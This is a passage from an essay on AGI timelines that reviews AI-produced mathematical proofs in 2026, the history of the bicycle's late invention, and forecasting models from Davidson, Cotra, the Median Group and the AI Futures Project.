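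Anthropic had also failed in an earlier attempt, when it asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 copies of itself checking the details, while the people in charge mostly told it to keep going. Claude did prove something new about how many of the zeros lie on the centre line, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. The number theorist James Maynard said these approaches offered no path to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right, since the proof came by another route.

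### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof descends from a method for a similar problem about polynomial equations, where the task is to show that an equation has about as many solutions as expected in a finite number system. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to do this. One constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and repeatedly so, in the sense in which (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each counts m times, then

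N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero that counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. Without the repeats, the limit would be a useless 1,000. Mathematicians check for repeats by differentiating the polynomial. The method was hard to transfer to the primes because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Levent Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the hypothesis eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. One of OpenAI's published arguments looked to Alpöge like Stepanov's method without the repeats. Alpöge then planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, that already worked together in a simplified version of the problem. Alpöge found the real setting that corresponded to that version.

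From there Claude did much of the technical work, including in areas where Alpöge had little expertise. Its most surprising suggestion was to replace the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain would use about √X lifts to deal with the primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's summary that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The earliest dated step in Alpöge's timeline came 45 days before the announcement.

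Most of the ingredients of the proof already existed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis, and the tools for the hard estimate come from established parts of number theory. Zador, who is not a mathematician, concludes that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The proof does stand out for its breadth. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields, and the steps of this one were spread over the equivalent of 12, more than for any of the others. In 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two came from different fields. These figures are rough because a program did the sorting from file names and the names of results.

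Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. I doubt the two are very similar. With ten possible moves at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-step arguments, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Claude had to choose promising steps, and choosing them well is a large part of what we mean by having ideas. The chain of √X lifts is an idea by any ordinary standard, even though the theta lift was decades old.

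Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every computer check of both the long and the short version succeeded. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers runs to 265 pages but still leaves thirteen steps to be proved in ordinary mathematical language. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that an argument must give people insight to count as a proof. If they are right, mathematicians still have work to do, but the hypothesis is true either way. A shorter explanation may also reveal a simple central idea, and the problem would then look more like one that stayed open for want of an insight than it does now.

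Stepanov's method and the first theta lifts were available fifty years ago, in 1976, but much of the other theory behind this proof was not. Somebody also had to see that these tools could be combined, and then carry out an argument that takes 76,000 lines even in its short form. The amount of labour was one cause of the delay, though people seldom suspect it in mathematics.

### Three hours per result

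OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is much harder to explain as a fluke than a single proof would be. Mowshowitz reported at the time that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

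If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, dividing the total by the 372 results gives

(4,000 ÷ 372) × $100 ≈ $1,100

at the low end and about $11,000 at the high end. This leaves out the cost of training the model, which was certainly far larger. Still, a mathematician's salary for a few weeks would cover it, and some of these problems had occupied specialists for decades.

By this point, using such a model took hardly any skill. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes with some bitterness how a user can find an open problem that a respected mathematician has published, paste it in, add a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Anderson contrasts this with the old way of grinding through examples and guessing at intermediate results to find out why they were wrong.

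djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. With a half-life of 100 years, we would expect about 21 out of a hundred conjectures to fall in 34 years, and 0.35 in six months. The old rate was therefore about what AI Impacts' data would suggest, and the new one is some ninety times higher.

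Counterexamples made up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. djbinder reports about the same share for AI results on the top 300 problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, for human results over the past decade. The share matters because finding a counterexample may take speed more than thought. To refute a claim about all numbers, a computer only has to find one number for which the claim fails.

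These results qualify the claim that nobody can schedule an insight. No one could have said in September which of the 4,000 problems a model would solve or make progress on. But someone with a model that does so for one problem in eleven can budget for the next thousand problems of similar difficulty and expect about ninety results. Accumulating results has become close to routine work, even though individual discoveries are as unpredictable as before.

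The proofs of VP ≠ VNP point the same way. The problem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when n = 20. A standard shortcut gives the determinant of a table that size in a few thousand operations. Since the late 1970s, people had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it has none, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, for the time being, the year's most important on the limits of computation. People had sought it for over forty years, and two companies published it on the same day. That makes it more likely that the problem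 had come within reach of anyone with a strong enough model than that either company just had a lucky idea.

### What the problems had been waiting for

Some of the problems stayed open only because they had received too little attention. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, though one may exist. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a remark deep in a 1981 paper that had settled Erdős problem 1089 without its author noticing. Anyone who looked at the list would have thought that mathematicians had been trying and failing to solve the problem for decades.

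Other problems had no published solution but were solved with standard techniques. Tao has described a long tail of Erdős problems that suited AI because hardly anyone had explored them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* likewise questioned how hard people had tried to solve the first problems that AI solved. Such problems stayed open mostly because few people were interested in them.

Problems can also lack attention when the experts who know them well don't know the right tool. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the first days after OpenAI's release. One of them, Roman Sauer, often replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions used this trick, and two papers based on it, on two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. Everything needed to start was in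 print, but presumably the people working on those problems didn't know the trick. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative."

A few problems do seem to have stayed open because an idea was missing. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open. The obvious plan was to find a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. A program for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such a formula, but according to Leech and colleagues, the new proof doesn't need one. If so, the specialists were held up by looking for a formula they didn't need, not by a shortage of labour or computing.

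In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026, and The Decoder reports that a week later human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. It is fair to call the technique a new idea, since people could use it so quickly to solve a different problem.

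Mathematicians' judgments of originality vary considerably from result to result. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a related conjecture by Erdős, thought GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196 came from "the Book", the imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credited all 372 October papers with clever new ideas, but he wrote within days of their release, before anyone could have read them all.

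Leech and colleagues are much less impressed by the most spectacular October result. It showed that no zeros of the zeta function lie in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. This limits the error in counting primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10⁸⁰, that is about 10⁷⁰, where the Riemann hypothesis gives about 10⁴⁰. They report a judgement of "nothing much" on its originality, and note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But a result can consist mostly of known parts and still be astonishing. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a thing without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

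A model fully solved about 230 of OpenAI's problems. Its results took about three hours of computing each on average, though OpenAI got the one about the zeta function by a separate procedure that probably took far longer. This weakens the usual inference from a long delay to a deep missing idea. Either these problems needed no deep idea, or deep ideas are easier to produce than people thought. The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress may need something more, though the next model may solve some of them.

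### A goal that nobody can check

AGI differs from a conjecture in ways that limit how much we can infer about it from mathematics. The statement of the October result about the zeta function takes nine lines of Lean. Once somebody has written those lines, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, even if the proof is too long for any person to read. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof within a day. Epoch AI has built a collection of unsolved problems on the same principle. Nobody knows the answers, but each problem has its own program that can check any proposed answer.

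No one can define AGI in nine lines, and no program can certify that a machine is an AGI. We can test for particular abilities, but people disagree about which of them are enough. In mathematics, a model has a great advantage if it can try 650 ideas and quickly find out which ones work. But a researcher with 650 ideas for building a general intelligence may have to spend months on each and then argue with colleagues about whether it helped. The wave of 2026 therefore probably overstates how quickly AI could find ideas that are missing from AI itself, except where there is a clear score, such as the speed of a training program.

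The lack of a checker also makes the failure harder to interpret. Before November 2026, everyone agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved, but people can disagree about whether AGI is still an open problem. AGI is an easier target in one respect, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible, whereas a conjecture may be false, or impossible to prove or refute from the usual axioms.

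### Why the bicycle came so late

Inventions resemble AGI more closely than mathematical problems do, because an inventor has to decide what to build as well as how to build it. In *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (2019), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asked why such a simple machine arrived only in the nineteenth century. It needs no modern science, and people had wanted a human-powered vehicle for centuries.

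| Date | Design | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1817 | Karl von Drais's running machine | Two wheels in line; the rider pushes off the ground |
| 1860s | French velocipede | Pedals on the front wheel |
| 1870s | High-wheeler | A huge front wheel, wire spokes, solid rubber tyres |
| 1885 | John Kemp Starley's Rover | A chain to the rear wheel, and wheels of similar size |
| 1888 | John Dunlop's tyre | Air-filled rubber |

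Crawford rejects two popular explanations for why the bicycle was invented so late. One is that the roads were too bad. Early riders managed on dirt roads and footpaths, and the roads improved largely after bicycles had become common, partly because cyclists campaigned for better ones. The other is that people had horses, but a bicycle was cheaper to buy than a horse and didn't need feeding.

Materials are a better explanation, but only for part of the delay. A cheap and comfortable bicycle needs light steel tubes, good bearings and rubber, which is why bicycles didn't sell in large numbers before the late nineteenth century. This doesn't explain why nobody rode a wooden one in 1700, since Drais later showed that a machine made mostly of wood could work.

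Crawford also accepts the explanation that the design was not obvious. For centuries, inventors who wanted a human-powered vehicle tried to build a carriage with four wheels and room for several people, which was far too heavy to be practical. Drais made something more like a mechanical horse, for one rider, with one wheel behind the other. Nobody had reason to expect that it would stay up when moving, since it falls over when standing still.

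Even after that, the design took decades to settle. If the pedals are fixed to the wheel, one turn of the pedals moves the bicycle by the wheel's circumference, π times its diameter. A wheel 1.5 metres across covers about 4.7 metres per turn. Riders in the 1870s sat dangerously high because they needed a wheel that large to go that far per turn. If a chain turns the rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel half the size covers the same distance. Chains and gears were already old, yet the Rover came 68 years after Drais's machine, and many people were building and selling bicycles for the last twenty of those years.

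Crawford thinks the deeper causes in the centuries before Drais were wealth and culture. Few people had the time and money to tinker, few customers could have afforded the result, and hardly anyone thought of trying to improve machines. The historian Anton Howes makes a similar point with the flying shuttle. A weaver passes a shuttle carrying the cross thread from one side of the loom to the other, and for wide cloth this took two people. In 1733 John Kay put the shuttle on a track and attached a cord, so that one weaver could send it back and forth with a tug. The device needed only wood and string. Weavers had been passing the shuttle by hand for thousands of years, and any of them would have gained from Kay's improvement.

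So people don't always promptly do what they can do and would profit from doing. The claim that AI would have been done 50 years ago needs a weaker premise, that people get such things done when enough of them are trying. AI has met that condition better than the bicycle did, because a whole field of people has been paid to work on it since 1956. Crawford's deeper causes therefore can't explain much of the delay in AI. His other two causes apply better. Weak computers held back neural networks roughly as poor materials held back the bicycle, except that they also made it hard to build a convincing prototype. And for decades most researchers tried to write down what a mind knows instead of building something that could learn it, much as the early inventors kept working on carriages. These researchers were skilled and worked hard, but more work of the same kind would not have succeeded.

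## How the argument should change a forecast

John McCarthy founded an AI project at Stanford in 1963. According to Moravec, its goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a journalist that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he expected it to take between five and 500 years. Muehlhauser (2016) found these remarks while reviewing old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust new ones.

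A forecast for a missing idea should look something like that range. Suppose AGI needed only grind and the work would take fifty years, give or take ten. There would then be almost no chance of finishing next year. Now suppose it needs a single idea that takes fifty years on average to find. The earlier formula for ideas that arrive at random gives a 10% chance of having it within about five years and a 90% chance within 115. Someone who used to expect fifty years of grind, and now thinks an idea is missing, should therefore give more weight to both very early and very late dates, rather than just moving the forecast later.

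Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) writes that some people expected flight and nuclear weapons decades too early, while others thought they were fifty years away when they were two years away.

### The record of past forecasts

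Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common. Among 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same pattern.

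Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data don't support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Another theory is that forecasters choose twenty years because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during their careers. The cluster of predictions around twenty years fits this theory, but Armstrong and Sotala call it weak evidence, and people could also arrive at twenty years by honest guessing. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI may wait decades, so experience does little to improve the guesses.

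Some early forecasts deserve their bad reputation. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start to design better machines around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so over eight years his estimate had moved sixteen years later.

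But people also exaggerate how foolish the field was. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers reported invented quotations in the same article.

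A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what experts thought. About 27% expected a machine with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty, and 42% in more than fifty. Hardly anyone thought such a machine existed in 2022, fifty years later, so the largest group was right. The old forecasts are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a weaker reason to add twenty years to whatever today's experts predict.

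### How much seventy failures should count

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, uses the long failure to develop AGI directly in a forecast. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI still doesn't exist, but learns nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being developed in the next year.

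Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same chance of success, but assume that nobody knows what that chance is. Before the first trial, pretend to have seen k trials with one success among them, so the chance for the first year is 1/k. Every real failure then adds one trial and no success. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

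1/(n + k).

For success at some point in the next m years, the chance works out as

m/(n + k + m − 1).

Between 1956 and 2026 there were seventy failures, if we grant that AGI has not arrived. The table shows how much depends on k.

| k | Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
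| 300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Laplace's own rule has k = 2, which means a starting chance of one in two per year. Anyone who started there in 1956 should have cut the yearly chance by a factor of 36 since then, while someone who started at one in 300 should have cut it by only a fifth. Seventy years without AGI should therefore have little effect on the forecasts of people who always thought it would be hard, and Davidson concludes that this failure is not strong evidence for a low chance in the near future. A very low forecast has to come mostly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

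In the earlier calculation for a single missing idea, the chance for the next decade was 18% however long people had waited, because we assumed we knew how often such ideas turn up. The hermit doesn't know, so each failure is some evidence that they turn up rarely.

Laplace's value for k is much too low for AGI, since it implies a 91% chance of success in the first ten years of research. The answer also depends on how we divide those ten years, changing to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Davidson chooses k by looking at comparable efforts. If a quarter of hard problems in computer science were solved within twenty years, for example, then 20/(k + 19) = 1/4, so k = 61. For 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had set themselves and achieved, the median completion time was 75 years. From several such comparisons, Davidson settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for k, with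 300 in the middle, and called all of the arguments for it fairly weak.

The starting year is also debatable. If computers before 2000 were too slow for any program to succeed, the failures before then are weak evidence about the years since. With k = 100, counting only the 26 failures since 2000 raises the chance of success in the next decade from 5.6% to 7.4%. The change is small because most of the hermit's doubt came from k.

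Whether we count trials by year or by effort makes more difference. A year with ten people working on AI is hardly the same trial as a year with a hundred thousand. Suppose we count each doubling of the largest training run as a trial, and that these runs doubled once a year on average over the seventy years but now double twice a year. The next decade then contains twenty trials instead of ten. With k = 300, the chance of success rises from 2.6% to 20/389, or 5.1%. Counting by effort raises the figure only if effort is growing faster than it used to, as it was when Davidson wrote.

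These are Davidson's estimates from 2021 of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

After weighting the different versions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

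One objection is that AGI probably needs several steps in a fixed order, so the early years had no real chance of success. In a model of this kind that Davidson tested, the yearly chance of success was much lower than in the simple model at first, but came within a factor of two of it after a few decades. By then several steps might have been complete, and the hermit can't tell how many remain.

A more serious limitation is that the formula ignores what AI systems can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories and proves famous conjectures, which is much better evidence than a count of failures. The formula is a reasonable starting point, but a forecast should also take this evidence into account.

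### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec also used his comparison of computers with brains to forecast when AGI would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The 1988 prediction comes from his book *Mind Children*, where he estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10¹³ operations per second. By the end of 2005 the supercomputer BlueGene/L was more than twenty times as fast as that, but nobody had built an AGI with it.

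Moravec may have meant 2038 rather than 2010 as the date by which AGI would arrive, in which case his forecast is still open. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted the book's prediction that the necessary computing power would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, looked through the book and found a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038, but no earlier date.

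Yudkowsky objects to the method whichever date Moravec intended. The arrival of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a builder with that knowledge needs. Only the hardware supply can be graphed neatly. It keeps rising while the amount needed falls as knowledge grows, so the two should meet eventually, but nobody can work out the date without knowing both. The brain runs on about twenty watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. We can't use the brain to work out how much hardware a builder needs either, because evolution built it by quite different means.

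Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors*, was the most elaborate attempt to answer this kind of objection. Cotra used several biological comparisons to guess how much computing it would take to train a human-level system, not just to run one. The lowest guess was the computing a brain does in one lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations. One of the highest was all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and other animals during evolution. Cotra weighted the guesses and estimated when somebody could afford the training run, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods. Astral Codex Ten's post *Biological Anchors* reports the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

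Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner and thought Cotra's report had the same flaw as Moravec's forecast. He expected the builders of AGI to find a different route, one that needed less computing than Cotra's and that nobody could yet describe. He also noted that the report's median was about thirty years away, in line with Charles Platt's joking law that every forecast puts AI thirty years ahead. He then checked Cotra's rate of improvement against the past. It seemed to imply that the networks people used before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its computing. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support him. If the gap they found in small training runs kept widening at the same pace, the older networks would have needed several hundred times as much computing as GPT-2.

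He was less successful at identifying the more efficient route, which fits his own argument. He mentioned mixture of experts as a technique that might become important, but said he didn't expect it to succeed. It has since become a standard part of large language models.

Several readers defended the attention to hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, argued that computing should get the most weight in a forecast because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy answered that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of methods, and asked whether the old search methods could match AlphaGo on any sensible amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another researcher, suggested that each method works well up to a certain amount of computing and then improves little,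 so a new method is valuable mainly because it lets the gains continue. If he is right, a trend that looks smooth can depend on a series of new ideas, and will break if the next one doesn't arrive.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, found that Cotra's report had come close on spending and the price of computing. The big error was in algorithmic progress. Relying mainly on one study of image recognition, Cotra had assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was nearer 200% in later data. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra had forecast.

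A simplified version of the model shows what this does to the date. If AGI needs R operations, the best run so far used C, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

log(R/C) ÷ log g years.

Suppose that in 2020 AGI was twelve orders of magnitude away. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it would take about 22 years and arrive in 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take about 12 years and arrive in 2032. The full models let the growth rates vary. When the analyst John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version by Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

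The largest error in the best-known hardware forecast concerned methods rather than hardware, and it made the predicted date too late. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge mattered more than the report allowed, and right about the direction of the error. But Astral Codex Ten also observes that no radically different approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and that effective compute had remained a useful measure. The reasoning models of 2024 came closest to the break Yudkowsky predicted. They changed how developers allocate computing power, but they are still trained neural networks built on language models.

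### Counting the insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast the ideas themselves. The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the main assumption that progress "relies on accumulating insights", which let a machine do more with the same resources. The group collected discoveries that it judged at least as important as the LSTM and found that these had appeared at a roughly steady rate since 1945. To turn that rate into a forecast, one also has to guess what share of the necessary insights people already have.

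The group's usual guess has a long tail, so the list of necessary insights could be very long. Suppose, for illustration, that people have found 100 insights, find two more each year, and have a 15% chance of completing the list each time the total doubles. Reaching 200 takes fifty years, so there is a 15% chance of AGI within fifty years. The next doubling takes a century. The forecast therefore stretches over hundreds of years, though early success is possible.

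Epoch AI compared this model with others in January 2023, filling in some of the figures by interpolation:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's count of trials | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Median Group's count of insights | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% |

The models differ mostly in their assumptions about new ideas. Cotra assumed that researchers could reach AGI by spending more and steadily improving known methods, whereas the low forecasts leave plenty of room for breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Epoch AI's staff gave the count of insights only 3% of the weight among the model-based forecasts. The rate of new insights might fall once people have found the easy ones, or rise as more people look for them. Counting also treats insights as roughly equal, but they are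 not if the transformer accounts for most of the progress measured over eight years.

The survey has its own problems. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and 738 replied. Their median date was, in effect, 2059. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047 for machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

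### Which ideas people think are missing

In another survey, in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% of respondents said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Journalists often reported this as doubt that AGI was near, but the question was not about when AGI would arrive.

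Someone can think that AGI may need new ideas and still expect it within about a decade. During 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI might need one or two more major breakthroughs and that it was perhaps five to ten years away. The missing abilities on his list included learning continually after training, planning far ahead and reasoning consistently. He expected to need both new ideas and larger training runs.

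Ilya Sutskever, one of the students who built AlexNet and later a founder of OpenAI, was also unsure about the date. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to twenty years away. He said that models generalise far worse than people, and that they can score very well on tests and then make mistakes a competent person would not. He thought that after several years of scaling, the field was returning to an "age of research", now with much bigger computers.

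Yann LeCun, whose group trained the digit reader of 1989, made the strongest case against language models. He argued that they lack lasting memory, real planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that making them larger would not fix this. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn, often from video, to predict how a situation will change.

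All of these statements predate the 2026 results in mathematics. Those results make it much harder to argue that models can't reason through a long and unfamiliar problem. They have less bearing on LeCun's claims about understanding the physical world, or on whether a model can keep learning for months in one job as an employee does, because a mathematical proof requires neither ability.

### Forecasts that expect AI to find the ideas

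The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The date changed partly because METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, had been doubling faster than the forecasters had expected, and partly because Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

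This second change was a matter of judgement, and it shows how hard it is to extrapolate from a score to a goal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the method tracks how quickly u − 1 doubles. A programmer who is three times as fast today would be five times as fast after one doubling and nine times as fast after two. This measure is closer to the goal, but it still can't reveal an obstacle that the trend hasn't reached.

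In November METR estimated that AI was causing most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as one good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

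Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put his median date for full automation at 2040.

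None of the early dates requires that people already have every idea needed. Lifland and colleagues can accept that something is missing, provided that artificial researchers will find it soon. Patel cites progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change of mind. Solving old conjectures is some evidence that AI can produce the ideas AI research needs, but a computer can check a proof in a way it can't check a new design for a mind. Erdil argued in 2025 that research also depends on computing power for experiments. If so, a large supply of artificial researchers would speed it up less than in proportion to their number.

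A forecast depends heavily on whether an idea is missing and how fast it can be found. Suppose there is an 80% chance of AGI within ten years if nothing is missing. If one idea is missing and would take people fifty years on average to find, the chance is 18%. It rises to 33% if the search is twice as fast, and to 86% if it is ten times as fast. Someone who is unsure whether an idea is missing should average the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case seems.

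| Speed of the search | AGI within ten years, if an idea is 50% likely to be missing | AGI within ten years, if an idea is 90% likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as people alone | 49% | 24% |
| Twice as fast | 56% | 38% |
| Ten times as fast | 83% | 86% |

Becoming convinced that an idea is missing halves the forecast if people search without AI, but barely changes it if AI makes the search ten times as fast. Anyone persuaded by the slogan about fifty years should therefore want to know how quickly AI can test a new idea about intelligence.
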